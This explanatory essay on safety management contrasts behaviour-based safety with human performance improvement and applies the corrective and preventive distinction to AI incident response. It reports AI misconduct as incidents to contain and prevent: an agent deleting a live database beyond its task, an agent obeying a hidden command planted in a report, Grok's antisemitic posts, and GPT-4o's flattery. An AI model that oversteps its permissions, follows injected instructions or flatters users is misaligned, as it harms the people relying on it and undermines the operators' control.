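# Corrective and preventive responses to individual failures in safety-critical systems, from industrial workplaces to AI

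## Two ways to respond to an unsafe act

In occupational safety, an unsafe act is an error or a rule violation by a person in direct contact with a hazard. An example is carrying a heavy box down a steel staircase without holding the handrail. Suppose a warehouse worker does this, slips and bruises her hip. Her employer can respond to the act by having a supervisor talk with her about the handrail and watch over the following weeks whether she uses it. Or the employer can respond to the conditions of the job by looking into why she was carrying a box down the stairs. She was doing so because the goods lift has been out of order since spring, and nobody has approved the repair.

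Safety specialists have built a method around each response. In behaviour-based safety (BBS), practitioners define safe behaviours, observe workers, and change what they do mainly through feedback and reinforcement. In human performance improvement (HPI), which comes from nuclear power, practitioners treat the unsafe act as a symptom and look for the organisational weaknesses behind it. Companies that build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar choice when a system gives dangerous advice or deletes the wrong files. They can change how the model behaves or change how they train, equip and release it.

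How much coaching can achieve depends on the job. Krause (2001), in *Moving to the 2nd Generation in Behavior-Based Safety*, sorts risky behaviour by how much choice the worker had. Holding a handrail is "enabled" if there is a rail, because the worker can choose to hold it, and "non-enabled" if there is no rail. A safe behaviour is "difficult" if it takes extra effort, such as fetching a ladder. The worker with the box belongs under "difficult" because she could have kept a hand free by splitting the load and making two trips. Coaching may get her to do that, whereas with a working lift she wouldn't need to carry the box on the stairs at all.

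### Containment, corrective action and preventive action

The first step is containment, which means stopping and undoing the harm of one failure without yet addressing its cause. Somebody has to clear the stairs and give first aid before anyone coaches the worker or repairs anything. Corrective action here means addressing the act or actor that failed, usually through coaching, so that the same act does not happen again. Preventive action means changing the conditions that made the failure likely and could produce others, such as the broken lift or the budget rule that kept it broken.

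In quality management, these words have other meanings, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines in its vocabulary standard, ISO 9000. *Draw up and monitor action plans with auditees* (Malaterre, 2017) gives the definitions of a correction, which eliminates a detected non-conformity (a failure to meet a requirement), and a corrective action, which eliminates the cause of a non-conformity and prevents its recurrence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives rework as an example of a correction. A preventive action, in the 2015 wording that ERA's *Preventive action* reproduces for European railways, eliminates the cause of a *potential* non-conformity. A note to that entry explains that preventive action is taken to prevent occurrence, and corrective action to prevent recurrence.

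So ISO draws its line between failures that have happened and failures that have not. Whether the cause lies in a person's habits or in the maintenance budget makes no difference to the label. ISO 45001, the standard for occupational health and safety, works the same way. According to Bureau Veritas' *ISO 45001 improvement*, a certification company's guide, an organisation must deal directly with the non-conformity and then go further, finding the root cause of the incident and addressing it through corrective action. The staircase shows where the two vocabularies part:

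| Response | Term used here | ISO term |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the spilled load off the stairs | Containment | Correction |
| Coach the worker to keep a hand on the rail | Corrective action | Corrective action, if her habit was a cause |
| Repair the lift whose failure sent her to the stairs | Preventive action | Corrective action |
| Overhaul a worn lift in another building, where nobody has fallen | Preventive action | Preventive action |

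The narrower usage has a practical advantage because it separates coaching the worker from repairing the lift. In ISO's terms, both can be "corrective action", so a company can close every item on its corrective action list without anyone noticing that all of them were talks with workers. The fifth edition of ISO 9000, *Quality management*, appeared in May 2026. ISO reports modified definitions in the foreword, so anyone writing a procedure now should take the exact wording from that edition.

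### Reason's two approaches

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, made the best-known case for looking past the unsafe act. *State of science* (2021), a review of thinking on human error, describes his models as part of the basic education of many people in safety-critical industries. His short article for doctors, *Human error* (2000), contrasts two approaches.

Under the person approach, managers trace unsafe acts to the individual's forgetfulness, inattention, carelessness or poor motivation. They respond with fear-based posters, another written procedure, retraining, discipline or public blame. Under the system approach, managers expect people to err even in the best organisations, and treat errors as consequences of conditions in the wider system. After an accident, they ask how and why the defences failed before asking who blundered.

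Reason concedes that blaming individuals is emotionally satisfying, that it suits managers to separate a worker's mistake from the institution's responsibility, and that the person approach is legally convenient, at least in Britain. But he argues that people stop reporting mishaps when they expect blame, so nobody learns which situations lead to errors. He also argues that removing poor performers does not solve the problem, because the best people often make the worst mistakes, and that mishaps recur in patterns, with the same circumstances provoking similar errors in different people.

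He also cites a finding from aviation maintenance, where about 90% of quality lapses were judged blameless. This is a good argument against punishment but a weak one against coaching, because a technician who is blameless for a slip may still make fewer slips after some practice. The figure also covers only one trade.

The argument from recurring patterns is stronger, and Reason builds his model on it. Hazardous systems have several layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained operators and procedures. He compares them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm normally occurs only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and they usually affect the defences only briefly. Latent conditions result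 from earlier decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and can go unnoticed for years. Some create problems in the workplace, such as time pressure, understaffing or fatigue, and others leave lasting gaps in the defences, such as an alarm that no one trusts.

Reason gives the example of Chernobyl, where the operators triggered the explosion by breaking plant procedures and switching off one safety system after another. Someone following the person approach would often stop the inquiry there. Reason argues that nearly every such act has causes that extend back in time and up through the organisation.

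He therefore argues that the form of the next active failure is hard to foresee, but a manager can find and fix a latent condition before anything goes wrong. He compares active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time but which keep coming until someone drains the swamp. The programme he recommends still targets the person, along with the team, the task, the workplace and the institution.

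### Where BBS and HPI come from

BBS resembles the person approach, but it grew out of applied behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology that changes behaviour by changing what follows it. In the 1970s Judi Komaki, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, ran a project in a bakery whose managers were worried about safety. The project relied heavily on performance feedback, and the results were encouraging, though Krause admits that they were measured over a short period. In 1979 Krause and a psychiatrist, John Hidley, took similar methods to a manufacturer of offshore drilling equipment in California. Around the same time Gene Earnest and Jim Palmer at Procter & Gamble were developing their own version, and Krause believes they coined the name.

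The central idea is reinforcement, which in the technical sense is a consequence that follows a behaviour and makes it more likely to recur. A prize that doesn't do this is not a reinforcer, even if it was intended as one. Krause prefers feedback to prizes and raffle tickets, because a worker who improves after hearing how she is doing has started to care about the performance itself.

The method changed considerably over its first two decades. According to Krause's account of his own practice, supervisors applied it to workers from 1980 to 1985, using lists of up to 100 behaviours. From 1986 workers ran much of it themselves, under the influence of the quality movement in the petrochemical industry. After 1997 he brought managers back in because programmes without them had not lasted.

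HPI came out of the commercial nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a body of the American nuclear operators, wrote course and reference material on human performance in 2002 and 2006. The US Department of Energy, which runs nuclear sites and national laboratories, modelled its own courses on INPO's and set out the approach in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009). The Department describes HPI as a way of thinking more than a programme, and rests it on five principles:

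1. People are fallible, including the best of them.
2. Situations in which error is likely are predictable, and an organisation can manage or prevent them.
3. The processes and values of the organisation influence how individuals behave.
4. People perform well because leaders, colleagues and subordinates encourage and reinforce good performance.
5. Organisations can avoid harmful events by understanding why mistakes happen and applying what past events have taught.

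The formula Re + Mc → ØE summarizes the strategy. Reducing errors (Re) and managing controls (Mc) leads to zero significant events (ØE). A control is anything that blocks an error, catches it or limits its consequences. The terms have no units and the zero is a goal, so the formula is not strictly mathematical, but the reasoning behind it is sound enough. Fewer errors mean fewer events, but only controls can make the remaining events milder. On the staircase, a habit of holding the rail reduces the number of falls, and a landing halfway down limits how far anyone falls.

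HPI calls Reason's latent conditions "latent organisational weaknesses". These are hidden defects in management processes or values that weaken controls or create error precursors, which are workplace conditions that make an error more likely.

The Department attributes about 80% of events to human error. Of that share, it assigns 70% to organisational weaknesses and 30% to mistakes by the individual at the equipment, so individual mistakes would account for roughly a quarter of all events. These are round numbers, for which the Department cites general books on accidents. The split depends on how far back an investigator looks, because one who stops at the operator's mistake will miss any organisational weaknesses behind it. The Department also cites a more specific count from a laboratory study for the US nuclear regulator, which found four latent failures for every active one in events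 that involved human error.

### Why the neat division fails

The recommendations of BBS and HPI advocates do not match the nominal division between the two methods, in which BBS corrects the worker and HPI corrects the organisation.

In BBS, an observer who sees a risky act is supposed to ask the worker what stands in the way of doing it safely, and to record the answer by category. Krause reports 13,264 risky behaviours from several sites. Facilities and equipment, together with failure to recognise the hazard, made up most of the barriers, and he concludes that hardware and management systems mattered more than personal choice. However, Krause heads a company that sells BBS, and the categories rest on what workers told an observer, when it is easier to blame missing equipment than to admit to not bothering. Even if his findings considerably overstate the workplace's role, they are still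 data about workplace conditions, which BBS has a reputation for ignoring.

HPI has the opposite reputation, but it also works on individuals. The U.S. Department of Energy wants managers and supervisors to observe workers in the field and give them coaching and reinforcement. In explaining the fourth principle, the department says, as a behaviour analyst might, that the consequences a person experiences reinforce both good and bad behaviour, and that immediate positive reinforcement is ideal.

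The two approaches do differ in where they start. In 10/12 Industry Report's *Human performance and behavior-based safety*, Dave Sowers, who trains companies in human performance, explains that BBS practitioners begin with the behaviour they want, check whether they are getting it, and then ask what in the individual and the organisation influenced it. This bottom-up view puts more of the attention on the worker. HPI made workers and the organisation jointly responsible from the outset. Sowers thinks nuclear power and aviation have kept this joint responsibility largely because a regulator holds their leaders to their part.

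The methods also go wrong in different ways. BBS can shrink into a scheme in which workers collect data on one another while their leaders change nothing. Sowers says that some vendors sell this because it requires so little of the buyer. Krause makes a similar complaint about supervisor audits that are aimed at discipline but labelled BBS. Outside regulated industries, HPI tends to drift in the same direction. Leaders assign the blame and the corrective actions, and after each accident they find a little less to change in themselves and a little more to change in the worker. Sowers repeats a saying that failing human performance programmes look a lot like BBS. Sometimes the reaction against this goes too far, and the worker is excused whatever happened.

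Unlike both men, the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has nothing to sell, and its *Behavioural safety approaches (behaviour modification)* is more measured than either. HSE accepts that behavioural programmes can change behaviour and get people talking about safety. It warns that they can shift the onus from management to the individual and tend to miss rare, severe risks, a problem it calls "boots not leaks". It advises companies not to start one unless they already have a strong safety management system and a safe workplace, which here means providing the lift before the coaching.

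### What a developer can change in an AI system

The same choice arises when software causes the failure. An engineer asks an AI agent (a language model that can act through software tools) to clear out a test database, and the agent deletes the live customer database. The company restores the data from a backup, which is containment. It can then make six kinds of changes.

- **Model weights.** A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, its weights. They turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Retraining changes these numbers.
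- **Training data and training tasks.** The developer sets the weights by training the model to predict large amounts of text, and then by giving it tasks and rewarding good results. If the tasks reward finishing quickly and never penalise a destructive shortcut, the model may learn the shortcut.
- **System prompt.** The company that deploys the model places standing instructions ahead of the user's request. It could add one about asking before any deletion.
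- **Filters.** Separate programs, often smaller models, check what goes into the model and what comes out, and block some of it.
- **Tools and permissions.** These settle what the agent can reach. With read-only access to the live database, it cannot delete the records, whatever text the model produces.
- **Release process.** This covers the tests before a launch, the person who approves it, how gradually the company extends access and what it monitors afterwards.

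Retraining the model on the failed request so that it stops and asks next time is corrective. Giving it read-only access is preventive, and so is fixing training tasks that rewarded the shortcut. A change to the system prompt can be either. Forbidding the deletion of this one database is corrective because it addresses the act, while rewriting an instruction that never distinguished test systems from live ones is preventive because it removes an error precursor.

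An AI system differs from a workforce in two ways that matter at every later step. First, its outputs are probabilistic. The model computes probabilities for the next token and the software usually draws one at random according to them, so the same request can go well many times and then badly. If a harmful output appears once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who repeats the request 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of seeing no failure. People are variable too, but nobody takes a worker's one safe trip down the stairs as proof that coaching worked. That mistake is more tempting with software, because an ordinary program normally gives the same result when a test is repeated.

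The second difference is that all copies of a model share the same weights. Coaching a worker changes only that worker, but retraining a model and deploying the new weights changes every copy that runs on them, for every customer and in tasks that have nothing to do with databases. Retraining the "individual" is therefore also a design change, closer to altering every staircase the company owns than to talking with the person who fell. Any benefit or damage spreads to every copy. Shared weights also make one copy's failure evidence about all the others, although copies may behave differently in practice because each works with its own instructions, tools and conversation. Reason had to argue that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, but this can almost be assumed for copies of one model.

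Applying BBS or HPI to AI outputs is an analogy, since Krause, HSE and the Department of Energy all write about people. The analogy is close for reinforcement, technically defined as a consequence that makes a behaviour more likely. This describes fairly well what happens when a developer rewards a model's output in training. The analogy is looser when it comes to finding causes. The BBS observer learns about the broken lift by asking the worker what stood in her way. A model will also answer that question, but its answer is another output and may not describe what caused the first.

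## Containing the harm and keeping the evidence

After the worker's fall, her supervisor can make the stairs safe without knowing about the broken lift. If he has time, he takes a few photographs first, because once the stairs are clear nobody can tell how big the load was or where it landed.

Regulators in some dangerous industries require companies both to contain the harm and to keep the evidence. The Department of Energy's *DOE Accident Prevention and Investigation Program Update* (2019) says that after an accident, contractors must limit the consequences, and preserve and document the scene as far as they control it. These duties can conflict, and American mining law specifies when preservation gives way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Preservation of evidence* (1977), a mine operator needs official permission to alter an accident site before the investigations are over, except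 to rescue someone, remove an imminent danger or save equipment from destruction. *Documentation Requirements*, guidance for Energy Department contractors who handle highly hazardous chemicals, adds that staff should barricade the scene, interview people and start collecting "transient information", which would include a gauge reading or a fresh memory.

The conflict between containing harm and keeping evidence is milder with software in one respect, because a company can copy a log without leaving the fault running. But the evidence is also easier to lose without noticing, such as when a log expires, a web page that the model read changes, or an engineer overwrites the faulty instruction with a better one.

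Microsoft advises staff who respond to AI incidents to prioritize containment over investigation but to do both in parallel. In a more formal version of this guidance, *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, it says staff should be able to carry out at least one containment measure within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the root cause.

### From one deleted post to a full shutdown

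*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts incident response from cybersecurity to AI and lists what a developer can do once a model is in use. It focuses on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but most of its measures also suit smaller harms. It assumes that the developer controls access to the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't stop them from using the model by suspending their accounts or withdrawing it.

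The lightest measure is to delete the output, such as a post, or to undo the action if the system took one. One deletion takes seconds and doesn't affect other users. But deletion doesn't scale well. Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first one. Some actions, such as a payment to a fraudster, may be impossible to undo. Deletion also doesn't change the model or remove copies that people have already made.

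Suspending an account stops one user from getting more harmful output. Developers can automate suspension so that it takes effect almost as soon as a monitor flags the user. It affects that user or, if the account belongs to a business, all of the business's customers. O'Brien and colleagues note that paying users are easier to identify than people who reach the model through a third-party app. Suspension makes sense against deliberate misuse. But if an ordinary request caused the failure, suspension only punishes the user who found the fault, and other customers can still trigger it.

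A developer can also limit a feature or a use by filtering outputs, disconnecting a tool, capping the number of prompts per hour or banning the model from high-stakes applications. The technical limits take effect immediately if someone has already built the controls. A ban on a use is slower, because the developer has to know what its customers are doing and penalise those who ignore the ban. Limiting a feature also affects its legitimate users. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company responds to misuse of AI agents by reinstating an hourly cap on prompts, but exempts customers it has already vetted, such as emergency services. The cap reduces the number of harmful outputs but doesn't make any individual output safer. Attackers can get around filters by rephrasing their requests. Microsoft considers lists of blocked inputs necessary in the first hours but "a losing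 proposition" as a permanent solution.

Changing the system prompt is also quick. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, told Fortune (2025) that it can alter a model's behaviour without a full update. The new instruction applies to every user of that deployment, whatever they ask about, so a hastily written one can worsen answers on unrelated subjects. The model's weights don't change, and the instruction may not override what the model learned in training. *The New York Times* tested this on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to The Decoder, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the political right on more than half of the questions by 11 July 2025, but its answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. The test measured political slant, so it is only indirect evidence about safety instructions.

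A rollback replaces the deployed model or configuration with an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o overly flattering. It can be fast if the old version is still ready to run. Users lose the new version's improvements, however, and products that customers have adapted to it may stop working. A rollback helps only if the update introduced the fault. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for withdrawing several versions at once when nobody knows whether the previous one is safe.

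Shutdown is the surest way to stop a model's output, but it is also the most disruptive. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. Switching off a model that is built into other companies' software can break that software, and in some industries people could die as a result. The developer also risks losing customers to less cautious rivals, which gives it a reason to hesitate. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers arrange fallback systems in advance and reserve the right to restrict access in their contracts. These measures make a shutdown easier to carry out, but the cause of the failure still has to be fixed before the model returns to service.

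The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) recommends containing the fault within the smallest possible unit, for instance by switching to another model or cutting off a single external service. Suppose a system looks up documents before it answers, and one of them contains personal data that nobody should see. The operator may have to shut down the whole system unless that file can be isolated while everything else keeps running.

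This advice is hard to follow because choosing the smallest unit requires knowing where the fault lies, and containment has to start before anyone knows that. Microsoft starts with narrow measures and widens them. Its staff block known bad inputs and restrict access in the first hour, extend the measures to related variants over the next 24 hours, and fix the source over the following days or weeks. This order suits a stream of abusive content in which each missed item does limited damage. If an agent is deleting databases, the company should instead cut off all write access first and then restore it piece by piece.

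### What to save, and why one rerun proves nothing

Restoring the database from a backup is the right response to the agent's deletion, but it may also overwrite traces of what the agent did. The company should copy these first:

| Evidence | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompt and earlier conversation | Whether the user asked for the harm or for something innocent |
| Complete output, with the time | What the harm was and who may have seen it |
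| Model version | Whether the failure began with an update |
| System prompt, exactly as the model received it | Whether a standing instruction contributed |
| Retrieved documents | Whether false or malicious text from outside steered the answer |
| Tool calls and their results | Where an agent went wrong and what it changed |
| Sampling settings | How much chance there was in the choice of each token |

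Sampling settings include the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to come up when the software draws the next one.

Often no single company holds all of this evidence. In a hypothetical scenario from the Japan AI Safety Institute, a planning agent reads a report containing a hidden command and ships an unauthorised order at night. The company using the agent investigates but lacks the records it needs. The developer insists that the model is working normally, the system's supplier cites an unexpected command, and the cause remains unclear.

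Companies keep few logs, delete them early and anonymise what users type for good privacy reasons, but Microsoft warns that these practices leave investigators with less evidence. It advises companies to decide how to balance privacy against investigators' needs before an incident. One compromise would be to keep deleting ordinary conversations early but suspend deletion for any that someone has reported.

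Without these records, an engineer can only rerun the prompt and see what happens. Suppose a request produces a harmful output in one attempt out of 20. The engineer changes the system prompt, repeats the request once and gets a harmless answer. That answer was certain if the change worked completely, but it still had a 95% chance if the change did nothing. The result is only about 1.05 times as likely after a perfect fix as after a useless one (1 ÷ 0.95), so it is very weak evidence that the change worked. For the same reason, a clean rerun before any fix doesn't show that the user invented the complaint. A harmful answer on the rerun is much more informative, because it shows that the failure is still there. The number of clean runs needed to show that a failure has gone is a statistical question for the checking stage.

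The rerun may not repeat the same experiment. The provider may have updated the model, and if the model searched the web the first time, the pages may have changed since.

### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Grok answers users publicly on X, the social network Musk also owns. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI's explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), begins with a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update affected code upstream of the bot and added a set of obsolete instructions to what the model received. xAI noticed the bad responses the next morning and began investigating at once. It switched the bot off on X after the update had been live for 16 hours, which means at about 3 p.m. So at least three hours passed between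 noticing the problem and stopping it, while the bot went on posting. By Microsoft's 60-minute standard this was slow, especially as xAI had an off switch and didn't need to know the cause to use it.

The investigation was more careful. xAI reported "multiple ablations and experiments" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models. In an ablation, an engineer removes one part at a time and compares the results. xAI traced the behaviour to three instructions, which told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, to understand a post's tone and reflect it in the reply, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these made Grok echo whatever hatred was already in a thread. Such tests required the exact text that the model had received.

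This is xAI's own account, and it changed over the week. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to the Associated Press' *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* (2025). The later explanation about obsolete code is more specific and compatible with that, but it doesn't settle what role another change played. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) found that xAI had updated Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. According to The Decoder, xAI removed that instruction from Grok 3 after the posts, although it wasn't among the three lines the company blamed.

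Most of the first steps were containment. xAI deleted posts and switched off the bot on X. It also announced on 9 July that it had taken action to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Such a filter can be a lasting control, but it catches the output without addressing the cause. Deleting the obsolete instructions went further, because they were an error precursor and removing them counts as a small preventive action. xAI also reported that it had "refactored the entire system" and added monitoring and pre-release checks. These changes would also be preventive if they addressed how old instructions could get into a live product unnoticed, but xAI's statement has too little detail to judge that.

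Deletion also made the posts harder for outsiders to examine, and the Associated Press had to rely on screenshots for some of them. xAI may well have kept its own copies, but a company that deletes harmful posts should save them first and be able to show an investigator what it removed.

xAI had promised preventive measures less than two months earlier. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody at the company changed the system prompt, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or video games. xAI restored the earlier prompt. It admitted that the change had got around its code review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. Newsday (2025) adds that in February, too, an employee had changed the instructions without asking anyone. After the May incident xAI undertook to publish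 its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock, according to The Decoder.

These promises did not prevent a second failure, though they may have prevented another of the same kind. Nothing in xAI's July account points to a rogue employee. The bad instructions came in through other code, which a check on prompt edits might never have covered, and publishing the prompt doesn't help much if other software adds to it afterwards. The failure of monitoring is harder to excuse, since the promised team should catch bad posts however the instructions got in. Either the team wasn't in place by July, or it was and the bot still ran until mid-afternoon.

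### Closing the incident too early

On 15 July xAI reported another problem, with the newer Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and answered "MechaHitler". xAI had deleted posts and removed the faulty code, but the name had already become a viral meme, which the model found through search. xAI changed the system prompt again, instructing Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later added the words "even when asked" (Willison, 2025).

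The typical mistake at this stage is to close the incident once the output has stopped. Complaints stop at about the same time, and the people who handled the emergency want to get back to their work, but stopping the output doesn't fix its cause. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of the response, with explicit criteria for ending it. *Documentation Requirements* gives contractors handling highly hazardous chemicals 48 hours from discovering a serious incident to appoint a team and begin investigating, or less where the department's own orders require it. An AI company could adopt the same rule and keep the incident open until someone has investigated the cause and decided which of the emergency filters, suspensions and prompt changes should stay.

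## Judging how much of the failure belongs to the individual

Once the harm is contained, the organisation has to decide whether the person who acted unsafely needs any attention, which depends partly on the kind of act. The U.S. Department of Energy's handbook separates errors, in which a person unintentionally departs from expected behaviour, from violations, in which a person deliberately breaks a known rule. An error can be a slip (the plan is right but the action goes wrong), a lapse (the person forgets something) or a mistake (the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong).

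One of the handbook's examples is an electrician who replaced the bulb in the indicator light of a hydraulic switch. He knew it was unsafe to turn the system on because others were working on it, but he pressed the switch out of habit after changing the bulb. This was a slip. It would have been a mistake if he had wrongly believed that the others had finished, and a violation if he had known the danger and deliberately pressed the switch for a quick test. A manager who knows only that he pressed the switch can't tell which of the three it was.

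According to the U.S. Department of Energy, most violations are well meant and come from wanting to get the job done. The department ranks a low chance of detection first among the circumstances that prompt violations, followed by the absence of anyone in authority and then pressure from the work group. It treats routine corner-cutting, which can become a habit, more leniently than violations committed for the thrill, which it calls reckless.

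### Skill, rules and knowledge

The right response also depends on how much the person was thinking at the time. Jens Rasmussen, a researcher on industrial safety, distinguished three performance modes by how much conscious control people exercise. The U.S. Department of Energy adds rough error rates, mostly from nuclear power:

| Mode | What the person is doing | Usual failure | Chance of error | Share of errors in nuclear power |
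|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Practised actions that need little thought, such as opening a valve | Inattention | Below 1 in 10,000 in ideal conditions | 25% |
| Rule-based | Matching a situation to a known rule, such as responding to an alarm | Misreading the situation or applying the wrong rule | About 1 in 1,000 | 60% |
| Knowledge-based | Working out an unfamiliar problem | A wrong picture of how the system works | 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 | 15% |

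The name "knowledge-based" is misleading because people work this way when they have no rules left to apply. The handbook suggests that "lack of knowledge" would be a better name.

Managers often respond to an error by sending the worker for retraining. For skill-based errors, the U.S. Department of Energy calls this a waste of time and an insult to the worker. An electrician who presses the wrong switch by accident already knew not to press it, and a cover over the switch or a chance to work without interruptions would help him more. Retraining suits rule-based errors better, because the worker has learned a bad rule or misunderstood where a good one applies. Knowledge-based errors need more analysis before managers choose a response, because a team that fails to solve a problem may lack technical knowledge or may know enough but communicate badly. Coaching and review by colleagues can help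 with both.

The 1988 rail crash at Clapham Junction in London, which killed 35 people, began with a rule-based error. An electrician who was rewiring a signal bent the old wires out of the way instead of cutting them back and insulating them. The wires touched nearby equipment, and the signal showed green when it should have shown red. Nobody had trained him properly or corrected his habits. He needed retraining, but so would anyone who had learned the job the same way.

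Anthony Hidden, who investigated the crash, warned that hindsight can make almost any human action look more flawed than it was. EFCOG (2021), a group of Energy Department contractors, opens its advice on investigations with his warning. An investigator therefore needs to ask what the worker knew and what conditions they faced at the time.

### The foresight test, the substitution test and the decision tree

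In what safety specialists call a "just culture", an organisation punishes reckless violations but not honest errors. Some organisations judge by the outcome instead, overlooking a shortcut for years and then disciplining whoever was taking it on the day of the accident. *Fundamentals of Human Performance (HPI100)* (2010), a course from Sandia, an American national laboratory, rejects this logic because the severity of an event depends on the defences. The error that causes a serious accident may be one that people have made hundreds of times without consequence.

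The U.S. Department of Energy recommends two tests that don't depend on the outcome. In the foresight test, investigators ask whether the person knowingly did something that an average member of the work group would recognise as making a safety-critical error more likely. Examples include clowning around on a forklift and signing off a job before finishing it. In the substitution test, investigators ask whether someone with similar skills and training would have behaved differently, given how things looked at the time. They can also ask the person's colleagues whether they could be sure they wouldn't have done the same. If the colleagues say "probably not", blame is very likely inappropriate.

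The substitution test is also one step in the culpability decision tree, which the Department adapted from Reason. Because the questions are subjective, a small team should answer them rather than a single manager, and it should go through them separately for each unsafe act:

1. **Did the person intend the action?** If not, it was a slip or a lapse, the least blameworthy kind of error. The team still goes on to step 3, because a slip is more culpable if the person was breaking a rule at the time.
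2. **Did the person intend the consequences?** If so, this is sabotage, and probably a matter for the courts.
3. **Did the person knowingly violate expectations?** If not, the team skips to step 5.
4. **Were the expectations available, intelligible, workable and correct?** If they were, the verdict is a possible reckless violation, which warrants sanctions. If they weren't, it is an organisationally induced violation.
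5. **Does the person pass the substitution test?** If a comparable person could have made the same error, it is probably blameless, and the team goes to step 7.
6. **Were there deficiencies in training, selection, assignment or experience?** If so, the organisation largely induced the error. If not, the verdict is a possible negligent error.
7. **Does the person have a history of performance problems?** This has no bearing on blame for the present error, but it may be a reason for corrective training or a different job.

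The diagram also has a box for whether the person reported the problem, but the written instructions don't explain how the answer should affect the verdict. The handbook remains influential, and much of the new material in the Department of Energy's (2024) standard on causal analysis is condensed from it.

### A skipped lockout

Suppose a technician has to clear jams from a conveyor belt. The rules require him to lock the machine out before he reaches in, by cutting the power at an isolator switch and fixing his own padlock to it so that nobody else can turn it back on. The isolator is in another room, and a lockout takes 12 minutes. The belt jams about eight times a shift, so locking it out each time would take about 96 minutes, but the production plan allows only 30 minutes for all stoppages. So the crew press the stop button and reach in, and their supervisor has watched them do it for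 two years. One day a colleague at the far end sees the stopped belt and restarts it, breaking the technician's finger.

He skipped the padlock deliberately, without intending to break his finger. He knew the rule, so the verdict depends on step 4. The rule was available, intelligible and correct, but it wasn't workable, because nobody could follow it eight times a shift and still meet the plan. Skipping the padlock was therefore an organisationally induced violation. If the isolator had been next to the belt and a lockout had taken one minute, the same act would have been a possible reckless violation.

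His colleagues would admit that reaching into a belt that someone can restart is dangerous, so he fails the foresight test. But they would also admit that they do it themselves, so he passes the substitution test. That test shows only whether he differs from his colleagues, and if a whole crew is reckless, every member passes. So there is good reason to stop the practice, but not to single him out.

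His employer should therefore not discipline him. It should tell the whole crew that nobody reaches into the belt without a lockout, and accept the lost production until it has moved the isolator or dealt with the jams. The team should also apply the tree to the supervisor's tolerance of the shortcut. A 1994 Energy Department guide, quoted in Manuele's *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), similarly says that nobody should hold a worker responsible for an unsafe act until the hazard analysis, the supervision and the review of procedures have proved adequate. In this case the supervision was clearly inadequate. Discipline becomes reasonable if the technician still skips the lockout once it takes a minute and his colleagues comply.

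### Where the percentages come from

Managers who want to skip these steps can find statistics that seem to show in advance how much of a failure belongs to the individual. H. W. Heinrich, a pioneer of accident prevention, published the best-known figures in 1931. He used 12,000 insurance claims and 63,000 records from plant owners, and attributed 88% of industrial accidents to unsafe acts and 10% to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions. He considered the other 2% unpreventable.

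Manuele, a safety consultant, tried to find Heinrich's original research and couldn't. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a later edition of Heinrich's book, told Manuele that he'd had only the earlier editions to work from. Manuele adds that insurance claims rarely record causes. But the most serious problem is the method Heinrich described. He attributed each accident to either a person or a mechanical condition, never to both, and told investigators to stop at the first proximate and most easily prevented cause.

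Pennsylvania figures that Manuele takes from a safety manual show how much the single-cause rule matters. In a study of 91,773 cases from 1953, hazardous conditions contributed to 92% of nonfatal injuries and unsafe acts to 93%, so at least 85% involved both (92 + 93 − 100). An investigator who had to charge each injury to one cause would attribute 93% to unsafe acts if she always chose the act when both were present, but at most 8% if she always chose the condition. Heinrich's 88% could therefore have come from almost any mixture of acts and conditions.

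In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, LoMastro, one of Heinrich's defenders, points out that an unsafe act need not be deliberate and may result from poor training or improper tools. That is fair, and Heinrich did write that management had the best opportunity to prevent accidents. LoMastro also argues that Heinrich never meant the figures as statistical data, but this is hard to believe because Heinrich cited 75,000 records. Krause put the share of behavioural causes at 80% to 90% in his first book, but by 2005 he considered dividing causes between behaviour and equipment unhelpful and potentially harmful.

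The usual replacement isn't much better. Manuele prefers the quality expert W. Edwards Deming's rule that 85% of problems come from the system and 15% from the worker. He reached a similar conclusion after reviewing more than 1,700 incident reports, but he also found that about 80% of them had inadequate information on causes, so they can hardly support a percentage of his own.

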